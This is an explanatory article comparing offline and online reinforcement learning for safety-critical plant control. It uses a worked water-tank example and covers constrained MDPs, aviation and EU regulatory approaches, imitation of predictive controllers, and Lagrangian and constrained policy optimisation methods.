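# Offline and online reinforcement learning for safety-critical control

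## What it means to learn a controller offline or online

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions earn the most numerical reward. Such a program can control a machine by reading its sensors and setting its valves, motors or heaters. Control is safety-critical when a mistake can injure people or wreck equipment, as in a power plant, an aircraft or a large cooling system. Engineers can train a controller for such a system before they switch it on and then freeze it, or they can let it keep learning while it runs the machinery.

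The choice between adjusting a controller during operation and fixing it beforehand is older than reinforcement learning. Adaptive control, which adjusts the controller while the system runs, dates from the 1960s, and its early uses included high-performance aircraft and self-tuning regulators for industrial plants (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). Designers using robust control instead look for one controller that copes with every disturbance inside stated bounds, then keep it unchanged (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). The same choice arises in modern learning methods, whose controllers, often neural networks, are much harder to inspect.

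### Plant, policy and reward

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a boiler, a grid or an aircraft. Reinforcement learning researchers tend to call the plant the "environment" and the controller the "agent". Sutton and Barto say in a footnote in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, that they chose these words only because more people understand them. The policy is the rule that maps the controller's observations to its actions, and for most purposes "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing.

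The state is the condition of the plant at a given moment, the action is what the controller does in response, and the reward is a single number that scores the result. The textbook's example is a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical. Its state consists of temperature and other sensor readings, plus the ingredients in the vat. Its actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, and its reward is the rate at which it produces the chemical.

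A simpler plant is enough for most arguments about safety. Take a tank whose water level x must stay at or below 10 m. Each minute an inflow q, anywhere from 0 to 1, raises the level, and the controller sets a valve opening u between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open). One minute later the level is

x′ = x + q − b·u

The valve gain b is how far a fully open valve lowers the water in a minute, and the engineers know only that it lies between 1.2 and 2.0. The controller has to choose u before the coming minute's inflow is known. Opening the valve uses energy, so a good policy keeps u small, and the reward can be −u.

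With that reward alone, the best policy keeps the valve shut forever and floods the building, so the problem must include the limit separately. A controller can respect the limit in this plant, because with the inflow at 1 and the gain at its worst value of 1.2, a fully open valve still lowers the level by 0.2 m a minute.

The standard mathematical form for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) and usually a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number a little below 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by it. To solve the MDP is to find the policy with the largest expected total,

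E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where t counts the steps. In the tank, discounting makes it cheaper to open the valve later than sooner. The cheapest policy therefore lets the tank fill and acts only near 10 m, so the reward pulls the plant towards its own limit.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The textbook treats this as a requirement on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the tank's valve tended to stick after long disuse, the state would have to include when the valve last moved as well as the level.

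Control engineers usually describe a system's dynamics as a known or partly known function plus a disturbance, as in the tank equation, while reinforcement learning researchers use transition probabilities. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the two forms are equivalent if the probability of each disturbance is specified. The tank set-up does not meet this condition because it gives ranges for q and b but no probabilities.

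### Where the data come from, and whether the policy still changes

People use "offline" and "online" to describe either the source of the training data (old logs, a simulator or the live plant) or whether the policy still changes after its release. Schoellig and colleagues use the words both ways within one tutorial. In their general discussion of control, learning is offline when it is separate from the controller's operation. In their pages on reinforcement learning, it is online when the learner can choose actions and observe the results, even in a simulator. By the second usage, a policy trained entirely in a simulator and then left unchanged is a product of online reinforcement learning, even though it never ran on a real plant during training.

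For plant safety, it is useful to distinguish offline from online learning by whether learning involves acting on the real plant. Offline learning uses logged data or a simulator without acting on the real plant, while online learning changes the policy as it acts on the real plant. Four common ways of obtaining a learned controller can be classified by this distinction.

| Way of learning | Training data | Acts on the real plant while learning? | Changes after release? |
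|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning from an existing controller | That controller's recorded observations and actions | No | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Logged actions with their results and rewards | No | No |
| Simulator training, then freezing | Trials in a simulator | No | No |
| Learning on the plant | Live trials | Yes | Yes, unless engineers freeze it later |

Supervised learning needs no reward. Engineers record what an existing controller does in each state and train a neural network to do the same. The existing controller may be a human operator or a model predictive controller, which at every step uses a model of the plant to plan ahead and then carries out only the first move. This planning is slow, and Schoellig and colleagues give speed as a main reason for training a network to copy the controller. The network also takes the same time at every step. The copy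 is never exact, so it can exceed a limit that the original stayed within.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of transitions collected by an earlier controller. Each transition records a state, the action taken there, the state that followed and the reward. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) stress in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that no transitions are added during training and that the policy is deployed only after training ends. The transitions include rewards, so the learner can look for a policy better than the earlier controller. This is difficult because a better policy may visit states that the data barely contain.

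A simulator removes that difficulty, because a policy can flood a simulated tank repeatedly without doing damage, but an accurate simulator can be hard to build. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), a study of chemical process control, rules out running partly trained agents on production plants because doing so is unsafe and expensive. It prefers historical data to simulators, which capture the real behaviour of chemical processes poorly. Levine and colleagues argue that simulators are popular in robotics because logged data are not enough to train a good policy, and that few people would otherwise go to the trouble of building an accurate one. They concede that using a simulator often works.

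A controller from any of the first three rows is frozen once it is in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls this "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI. Real projects mix the rows, though. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller for the acidity of open photobioreactors, which grow microorganisms in light. It learned offline from the records of a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry, and was then fine-tuned online every day. Another project trained a controller for an industrial distillation column on historical operating data, then fine-tuned it on the column itself. Either controller could truthfully be called "trained offline", but an inspector given only that description would not know whether last month's test results applied to the policy now running.

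### A budget, a probability or a hard limit

The most common way to add a safety limit to an MDP is to add a cost. In a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, every step has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

For the tank, c could be 1 for every minute above 10 m and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) attributes the popularity of this form to its convenience, since the cost has the same structure as the reward and algorithms for one extend readily to the other.

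A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. The designer might require that on at least 95 per cent of days the level x never passes 10 m. A hard constraint allows no exceptions, so x ≤ 10 must hold at every minute, for every inflow from 0 to 1 and every gain from 1.2 to 2.0.

The same policy can satisfy the budget and break the hard limit. Suppose an engineer assumes the gain is at the optimistic end of its range, b = 2.0, keeps the valve shut up to 9 m and sets u = (x − 9)/2 above that. If the gain really is 2.0, the level never passes 10 m. If it is 1.2, a level x above 9 m becomes 0.4x + 5.4 + q a minute later. On ordinary days, if the inflow stays below 0.3, the water never passes 9.5 m. But suppose that on one day in a hundred a storm begins with the water at 9 m and holds the inflow at 1 for eleven minutes. The level rises to 10.0, 10.4 and 10.56 m in the first three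 minutes and then approaches 10.67 m, so it spends ten minutes over the limit.

A policy that violates the constraint for ten minutes on one day in a hundred averages 0.1 minutes of violation a day, which is half the budget of 0.2 minutes. It also meets the 95 per cent chance constraint, because 99 days in a hundred have no violations. Yet the tank overflows three or four times a year. Training against the budget alone would not correct this, and would push towards an even laxer policy because opening the valve uses energy.

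Whether a budget is a sensible rule depends on what happens at 10 m. It is sensible if 10 m is an alarm level with a metre of wall above it, but not if it is the rim of a tank that stands over electrical switchgear. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make the same distinction in *SB-TRPO*. They accept a budget for wear or for a robot's battery, but reject it where any violation is a catastrophe, and they complain that most research uses positive budgets regardless, such as 25 in the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists attitude limits in aerospace and voltage limits in power systems as hard limits, and reserves soft limits for simulated training, preferences and small violations from which the system can recover.

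The problem comes more from the positive budget than from the expected value. A cost cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues use this to turn the CMDP into a hard-constraint problem by setting d = 0. A small positive budget also limits the probability of a violation, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the two kinds of constraint. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 minutes a day would therefore guarantee that at least 99 per cent of days are free of violations. The bound is loose, however, when violations come in runs. The storm policy already keeps 99 per cent of days free of violations, but it would exceed a budget of 0.01 because its expected cost is ten times that. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft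 Barriers* (2022) describes the same problem in practice, where methods that work through expected cumulative cost often have trouble enforcing a chosen bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

The expectation in a CMDP is normally also taken over the possible starting states, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) argues that this lets a policy remain unsafe from some of them. A tank controller could prevent overflow from most starting levels but let the tank overflow every time it starts at 9.9 m. Discounting also hides late violations. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a minute of overflow 1,000 minutes into the run adds only about 0.00004 to the total cost.

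A chance constraint can be looser than it sounds, depending on the period its probability covers. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step. With one-minute steps, a 99.9 per cent chance of staying within the limit at each step allows the tank to be over the limit for an average of 1.44 of the 1,440 minutes in a day. If the minutes were independent, only about 24 per cent of days would pass without a violation at that rate.

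### What a guarantee covers

Claims that a learning method is "safe" differ in when the safety holds, how strong it is and when anyone can know about it.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods by whether every intermediate policy respects the safety limit or only the final one does. Wachi and colleagues note that offline methods are automatically safe during training because training does not interact with the plant. This does not guarantee safety when the controller first enters service. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the term "provably safe" only to methods with hard guarantees during both learning and deployment.

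The value of a guarantee for the final policy depends on where the controller learns. If it learns in a simulator and is then frozen, training ends before deployment and its mistakes do no damage. Wagner and colleagues assume this setting and leave safe exploration out of their scope. When a controller learns on the plant, the same guarantee applies only after training, by which time all the violations made during learning have already happened on the plant.

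The weakest common guarantees concern an average, as with regret, which is the reward lost during learning compared with always using the best allowed policy. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, considers regret suitable where occasional mistakes are tolerable. Stronger guarantees hold with high probability. Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, for example, the learned policy has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best achievable reward after a given number of trials. The strongest guarantees are worst-case and cover every disturbance within a stated range.

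A worst-case guarantee is stronger than a budget or a chance constraint, but it can be easier to check. For the tank, a worst-case proof needs only the ranges of q and b, which the engineers have. To check a budget or a chance constraint, they would also need to know how often storms come and how long they last, and a plant's records may contain very few storms. However, Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter constraints usually lower reward. A tank controller that prepares every minute for full inflow and the weakest valve in the range will often open the valve earlier than necessary. The worst-case guarantee also holds only within the assumed ranges, and a clogged valve with a gain of 0.9 is outside them.

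The last difference is whether operators learn about safety in advance or in retrospect. A regret bound of 50 over 1,000 runs can be proved before the first run, but it doesn't show which runs will go badly. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) argue that existing algorithms reveal little about the quality of the current policy before it runs. They propose that the algorithm issue a certificate before each run that bounds how far the policy can fall short of the best one, so that a person can step in if the bound is too large. These certificates bound the shortfall in reward, but operators who need to keep water in a tank would want a similar bound on the water level.

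In an a priori analysis, engineers prove or measure a controller's safety before the controller acts on the plant. They need to analyze only one policy if the controller is frozen, but if it keeps learning, they have to analyze either every policy it could learn or a fixed component between the policy and the plant.

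## The case for learning offline and freezing the controller

The main argument for training a controller offline and freezing it before it acts on the plant is that safety approval applies to one fixed function from sensor readings to commands. When a regulator or the plant's own safety engineers approve a controller, their tests and proofs concern that function. If the controller keeps learning, it soon computes a different function from the one they approved.

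Even a small change to a controller can invalidate a proof that it is safe. In the water tank, the rule u = (x − 9)/1.2 starts opening the valve at 9 m and keeps the level at or below 10 m for every inflow and valve gain in the stated ranges. Suppose an engineer proves this, and the controller then keeps learning through a dry month. Opening the valve uses energy, so learning raises the starting point to 9.1 m. The tank never comes near overflowing that month, so the data give no reason to reverse the change. In the next storm, if the valve is at its weakest, the water reaches 10.1 m.

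Test results also go out of date when the controller changes. Suppose engineers want 99 per cent confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT), so they need about 46,000 hours without a failure, or a little over five years. A fleet of 200 aircraft with the same frozen controller, each flying eight hours a day, flies that many hours in 29 days. If the controller instead learns separately on each aircraft and updates every night, the fleet soon has 200 different controllers, and each version flies for only eight hours. A simulator can run the hours faster, but engineers would have to run them again for every version.

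Freezing the controller also makes accidents easier to investigate. Investigators can feed the recorded sensor readings back into it and see which command it gives. If the controller has kept learning since the accident, they first have to recover the version that was running at the time.

### The release cycle

Engineers can still improve a frozen controller by changing it away from the plant, testing it as they tested the old one, and releasing it as a new version.

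The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes such a process in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The applicant first states the operational design domain, which is the range of every condition the model must handle. For the tank, this would be an inflow from 0 to 1, a gain from 1.2 to 2.0 and a level up to 10 m. The domain determines what data the applicant needs, and the applicant must be able to trace those data to their origin and show that they represent the domain. For example, a log from a year without storms would not represent the tank's domain.

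The engineers then divide the data into three sets. They fit the network's weights to the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and keep the test set apart to measure the network's error. If they adjusted the network each time it did badly on the test set, the test set would gradually become training data and the measured error would be too low.

The network that flies needs testing too, because it may differ slightly from the trained one. Engineers usually have to adapt a network to the onboard computer, for example by rounding its weights. EASA therefore distinguishes the "trained model" from the "inference model" that runs in service, and expects verification of both. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws it as a W, which adds the steps for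 data and learning.

After approval, version control ensures that only the tested and approved model goes into service. The operator then records data, partly to detect drift, a change in the plant or its surroundings that makes the training data out of date. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes this monitoring part of the existing programme for monitoring aircraft safety in operation. The designer may use the recorded data to train an updated controller, but the update must pass safety assurance before release. A new version can also run alongside the current one before it takes control. *Proposed Issue 3* of the EASA paper allows such "shadow operations", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters.

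Assurance is often the slowest step in the cycle. The FAA acknowledges that the need to assure each update limits how often designers can release one, and it wants methods whose effort is proportionate to the revision. If a full assessment takes six months, a plant may run that long with a controller known to be faulty. Faster testing would bring frequent releases closer to continuous learning, though each version would still have to pass its tests before it acted on the plant.

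### What aviation regulators accept

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose algorithm the designer directly controls, from "learning" AI, whose algorithm adapts in operation. It avoids the words "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an internet connection.

The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because the designer completes safety assurance before the system enters service. It says that qualifying each version of a learning AI, which keeps changing in service, is impossible, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. It regards such systems as "ongoing research topics" and worries that one may learn something anomalous or inaccurate in service and become less safe than when it was first assessed. New regulations might be necessary, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or recurrent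 certification.

In July 2024 the FAA gave methods for learned AI, which is frozen after training, priority over methods for learning AI, which keeps learning in operation. It thought regulators might agree on methods for safety-critical learned AI within three to five years, but expected methods for learning AI to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. Aviation has some experience with learned AI. The FAA points to ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, in which risk models developed through machine learning replaced an algorithm that engineers had designed scenario by scenario.

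A learning controller may be safe, but the FAA objects that nobody yet has an accepted way to demonstrate it. Freezing the controller gives engineers a fixed network to test, but doesn't make the network easier to understand. In conventional avionics, engineers trace each part of the software to a requirement. The FAA concedes that they cannot do this for a neural network with thousands of weights, and that they may be unable even to identify how it could misbehave.

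Issue 2 of EASA's paper covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It treats supervised learning in depth and sets initial objectives for unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA postponed reinforcement learning to a later issue.

EASA was also cautious about frozen models. Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could cause, with A for catastrophic failures and E for failures that do not affect safety. EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning only outside levels A and B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It gave the lack of operating experience as one reason, and said that ways of meeting some of its harder objectives did not yet exist. Under that guidance, even a frozen learned controller could not perform an aircraft's most critical functions. Aviation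 practice therefore supports freezing as a condition for approval, but gives little evidence that freezing is sufficient where a failure would be catastrophic.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its guidance for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. An applicant could still train a policy in a simulator and freeze it, so including reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in service.

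Concept papers are guidance, and EASA is drafting the rules separately. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

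### Rules for other plants

Outside aviation, the AI Act is more open to continued learning. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which could include a learned controller at a power plant. Article 15 allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release, but their developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops.

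Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that a learning system makes after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. A provider could therefore get a range of future policies approved, but would need to know that range before release. For the tank, the provider might let learning move the valve's starting point anywhere between 8.5 and 9.0 m, after showing that every rule in that range keeps the water below the rim. The duties for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate.

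IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, is stricter. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. The 2010 edition lists both using artificial intelligence to correct faults and dynamically reconfiguring software as "not recommended" for levels 2 to 4. Both entries concern software that alters its own behaviour in service, though neither exactly describes a learning controller. The standard also requires anyone who modifies safety software to analyse the effects and return to the appropriate stage of development.

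A general rule on plant changes creates a similar obstacle at American nuclear plants. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change a plant from the description in its safety analysis without a licence amendment only if the change meets a list of criteria. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions. The operator must record a written evaluation explaining why the change meets the criteria. An engineer can write this evaluation for a new frozen controller, but if the controller will keep learning during operation, the evaluation would have to cover everything it might learn.

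### Why engineers copy an existing controller

Many engineers who want a frozen controller use supervised learning to copy a controller they already trust, instead of using offline reinforcement learning or training in a simulator.

When a network learns to imitate a trusted controller, engineers know the right answer for every example. They can hold back a tenth of the examples and measure how far the network's answers differ from the controller's. They cannot test a policy from offline reinforcement learning as directly with logged data, because the log records what followed the old controller's actions, not what would have followed different ones.

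If the teacher is a program, it can also label states that the plant has never visited. The tank's records may contain no storm that began with the water at 9.9 m, but an optimiser can still calculate how far to open the valve in that case. With a human operator as the teacher, engineers mostly have to rely on the situations the operator happened to face, and two operators may have responded differently to the same one.

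Copying an existing controller involves no exploration, so the learner doesn't have to flood a tank during training. It also uses no reward, so a badly chosen one can't spoil the result, as it did with the tank policy that saved energy by keeping the valve shut. The copy can still reproduce the original controller's faults, but the engineers have usually had years to find those.

One of the three applications the FAA expects to study first is using AI to efficiently solve equations that would otherwise take too long to solve in real time. A network that copies a model predictive controller does this.

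The weak point is that the network's copying errors can compound. Even a small error moves the plant to a slightly different state, where the network may make a larger one, and over many steps the plant can drift into states that the training data do not contain. A low average error on held-out examples does not rule out this drift.

### A teacher that tolerates its copy's errors

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, handle copying error by designing a predictive controller that would still respect the plant's constraints if every command were wrong by up to a fixed amount η. They then train a network to copy this controller and test whether the network's commands stay within η of the controller's. If they do, the network's errors are within the range the controller was designed to tolerate.

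The tank shows how this works. To stay at or below 10 m with the strongest inflow and the weakest valve, the controller needs

x + 1 − 1.2u ≤ 10, or u ≥ (x − 9)/1.2

A teacher that follows this limit exactly leaves no room for error. If the copy opens the valve slightly less than the teacher would, a storm can push the water over the rim. So the engineers choose a tolerance, say η = 0.05, and build it into the teacher:

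u = (x − 9)/1.2 + 0.05

with the valve shut when the formula gives a negative number. If the copy is never more than 0.05 away from this, its command is always at least (x − 9)/1.2, so a level at or below 10 m is still at or below 10 m a minute later. The same reasoning applies to the following minute, and so on for as long as the tank runs. Errors cannot build up into an overflow, because the argument holds from every permitted level.

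The drawback of the safety margin is that, under a steady inflow, the teacher holds the water 6 cm lower than the rule would without the margin. The valve also limits how much error the teacher can tolerate. At 10 m the basic rule already opens the valve to 0.83, and it cannot open beyond 1, so η can be at most about 0.17.

Training normally minimises the average error, but the engineers have to check the largest error. A network could be wrong by 0.01 on average and still open the valve 0.07 too little at 10 m. In a storm with a weak valve, that would raise the water to about 10.02 m.

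Most plants have several interacting states and no formula as simple as the tank's. Hertneck and colleagues use a robust predictive controller that treats the copying error as a disturbance and keeps each planned state some distance inside the real limits. This margin grows along the plan, since errors from several steps can combine, but it levels off because the method requires a plant on which feedback can shrink the effect of old errors. The controller can therefore find a new plan within the limits at every step, even if the previous command was wrong by η.

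After training, the network controls a simulated plant from randomly drawn starting states, and a test compares its command with the teacher's at every step. A run passes only if the difference never exceeds η. Because the network is in control during these runs, the test covers the states its own errors lead to.

From the share of runs that pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on the share that would pass if they could test every starting state. In its one-sided form, after p independent runs and with confidence 1 − δ,

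true share ≥ observed share − √( ln(1/δ) / 2p )

Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 runs, all of them passing, to show with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of starting states are safe. An exact calculation for a test without failures requires only 459. If the network fails the test, the engineers can give it more examples or redesign the teacher to tolerate a larger error, which makes the teacher more cautious.

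Hertneck and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor, a standard test problem for nonlinear control. The teacher's guarantee holds with certainty for any error up to η, but the network's guarantee is statistical. The remaining 1 per cent of starting states could all lie where mistakes matter most, such as the last few centimetres below the rim. Engineers can reduce this risk by sampling more heavily there, or use network verification to try to prove a bound on the network's error in every state.

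The guarantee also depends on the plant model. The basic version of the method assumes that the model is exact and that the copying error is the only disturbance. If the real reactor behaves differently, the teacher's plan and the simulated tests can both be wrong in the same way, and comparing the network with the teacher will not reveal the error. A teacher for a real plant therefore needs an extra margin for model errors.

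### Can a frozen copy be good enough?

Critics object that a controller trained to imitate a teacher seldom outperforms it. Supervised training counts any departure from the teacher's actions as an error, even one that would save energy. For example, a tank controller trained on a cautious operator's actions will open the valve as early as the operator did. Reinforcement learning can search for a better policy, which is why people accept its difficulties.

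Those who favour copying reply that the copy should be compared with the controller that would otherwise run the plant. An optimiser that takes ten seconds to choose a command cannot control a machine that needs one every hundredth of a second, so without a fast copy the machine would need a simpler controller. The copy can outperform that controller even if it is slightly worse than the optimiser. Engineers can also give the optimiser a more detailed model or let it plan further ahead, because its calculations only have to finish before training ends.

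This is a good answer where engineers have an accurate model, but many chemical plants lack one. If the only thing to copy is the present operator or feedback controller, the copy will at best be about as good. It may still save labour, but better control requires another method.

The other objection is that a frozen controller cannot adapt. Suppose the tank's valve clogs until its gain is 1.1, below the range the engineers assumed. A fully open valve could still hold the water at 10 m in a storm. But the teacher with the 0.05 margin does not open it far enough, and in a long storm the level settles at 10.03 m. A controller that had learned the new gain would have opened the valve further and kept the water in the tank.

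Supporters of freezing answer that engineers should allow for wear at the design stage. Here they could have assumed a gain as low as 1.1 from the start. But the valve has only so much spare capacity, and they have to divide it between wear and copying error. If b is the lowest gain they allow for, they need

1/b + η ≤ 1

The copy can be wrong by up to 0.17 with a gain of 1.2 and by up to 0.09 with a gain of 1.1, but it must be perfect with a gain of 1.0. Below 1.0, even a fully open valve cannot keep up with the strongest inflow, so learning would not help either. An adaptive controller needs less spare capacity while the valve is in good condition, which is an advantage if that capacity is expensive.

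When the plant changes in a way that nobody allowed for, the frozen controller needs a new version. Operators have to notice that the valve is removing less water than it should, and engineers have to train, test and release the replacement. Until then, the operators can keep the tank lower, restrict the inflow or switch to a simpler controller, but they lose some production by doing so.

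## The case for learning online under a constraint

A controller that keeps learning on the plant can adjust to a clogged valve without waiting for engineers to train, test and release a new version. Supporters of online learning also argue that logs and simulators have errors that can be discovered only on the plant itself.

Suppose electricity is cheaper at night. The tank's controller could save money by letting the water rise during the day and draining it after dark. The old controller always drained early, so its logs contain no evenings with high water. The simulator omits an upstream factory that empties its own tanks at eight o'clock, because the designers didn't know about it. The operators will learn the effects of draining late only by trying it on the tank.

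While the controller learns, the water will sometimes pass 10 m, which is acceptable if 10 m is only an alarm level. Many limits are like this because the harm builds up slowly, as with wear on a pump or emissions averaged over a year. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples the average power a wireless transmitter radiates and how often a self-driving car brakes. Enforcing a limit at every instant can even be too strict. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a drone can safely draw a lot of power for a short time, as long as it does not empty its battery.

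For limits of this kind, the cost budget of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is close to what the operators want. The difficulty is staying within the budget while the policy is still changing.

### Putting a price on the cost

The Lagrangian method gives each unit of cost a price. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the budget. The price is a number λ ≥ 0, the "multiplier", and the method works with

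L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Each round of learning has three steps. The controller runs the plant with its current policy while the program measures the average cost. The program then improves the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward. Finally it changes the price, by a rule that appears in Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), *Constrained Policy Optimization*:

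λ_new = max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − d))

Here α is a step size. The price rises when the measured cost is above the budget and falls when it is below.

In one example, draining the tank early costs €50 a day in electricity and leaves the water above 10 m for an average of 0.1 minutes a day. Draining late costs €40 but averages 2.1 minutes, which exceeds the budget of 1 minute. Late draining saves €10 and adds 2 minutes, so it is worthwhile when the price λ is below €5 a minute. If λ starts at 0 and α is 1, the controller drains late for five days, and each day adds 1.1 to the price. On the sixth day the price is 5.5, so the controller drains early. That lowers the price to 4.6, and the next day it drains late again.

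From then on the controller switches between the two policies, draining late on about 45 per cent of days, and its average settles at the budget, which neither policy would achieve alone. As Bura and colleagues note, a CMDP may have no optimal deterministic policy, so the best solution can be a random mixture.

The price also gives a limit on the total overrun. Each round changes λ by at least α times that day's overrun, which is negative when the day is below budget. If λ starts at 0, the net overrun after any number of days is therefore at most the current λ divided by α. In the example the price never goes much above €6, so the net overrun never goes much above 6 minutes, however long the tank runs.

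That total understates the overruns because days below the budget cancel days above it. If they don't cancel, each late day adds 1.1 minutes, or about 5,000 minutes over 10,000 days. Researchers call this stricter total the "strong" violation. The net total is a fair measure for pump wear, but the strong violation is better if each long overrun does its own damage.

### Constrained policy optimisation

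The Lagrangian method guarantees, at best, that the policy will stay within the budget once learning has converged, so the policy may exceed it during training. Simão (2023) observes in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most learning algorithms for CMDPs have this weakness.

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. Engineers cannot know a new policy's exact cost without running it, so CPO estimates the cost from data that the current policy has already collected. The estimate is reliable only if the new policy behaves much like the current one. Each update therefore looks for the best policy within a small "trust region" around the current policy π_k:

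maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward from taking action a once in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy from the start. A_C is the same quantity for cost. The expectations use the states that π_k visits and the actions that the new policy π would choose there. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two policies choose actions, δ is the size of the trust region, and γ is the discount factor.

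For a neural network with thousands of weights θ, this problem is still too hard to solve directly, so CPO replaces the cost constraint with a straight-line approximation:

J_C(π_k) − d + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0

The vector b contains the rate at which the cost changes with each weight. Suppose the tank's policy had only one weight, the evening level at which it starts draining. If the current cost is 0.9 minutes, the budget is 1 minute, and each extra centimetre adds 0.05 minutes, the update may raise that level by at most 2 cm.

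CPO then shortens the step if the sampled estimates still show a violation. If no step within the trust region keeps the cost within its limit, it takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering the cost. It also calculates the penalty weight on the cost from scratch at every update, so it does not have to wait several days for the weight to rise.

Since the constraint uses an estimate, an update can still overshoot. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's cost satisfies

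J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The overshoot is measured from the budget, so the errors of successive updates do not pile up.

However, the bound is very loose when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an overshoot of 140 units. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To limit the overshoot to one unit, δ would have to be about 0.0000005. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is guaranteed to stay within the budget, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice.

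The experiments tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit throughout training. The Lagrangian method usually finished within the limit but strayed from it during training. In one task, it kept a four-legged robot roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around update 350, and then the cost rose sharply. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simpler tasks but could sharply reduce the reward. A fixed penalty weight did worse still. In the same four-legged task, a weight of 1 led to huge violations, and with a weight of 5 the robot never earned any reward.

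These results favour CPO over a simple Lagrangian method, but they do not guarantee safety. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list no proof of safety, either during or after training, for CPO or the popular Lagrangian methods for neural networks. The proofs by Achiam and colleagues apply to exact solutions of the update, but the implementation uses samples and approximations.

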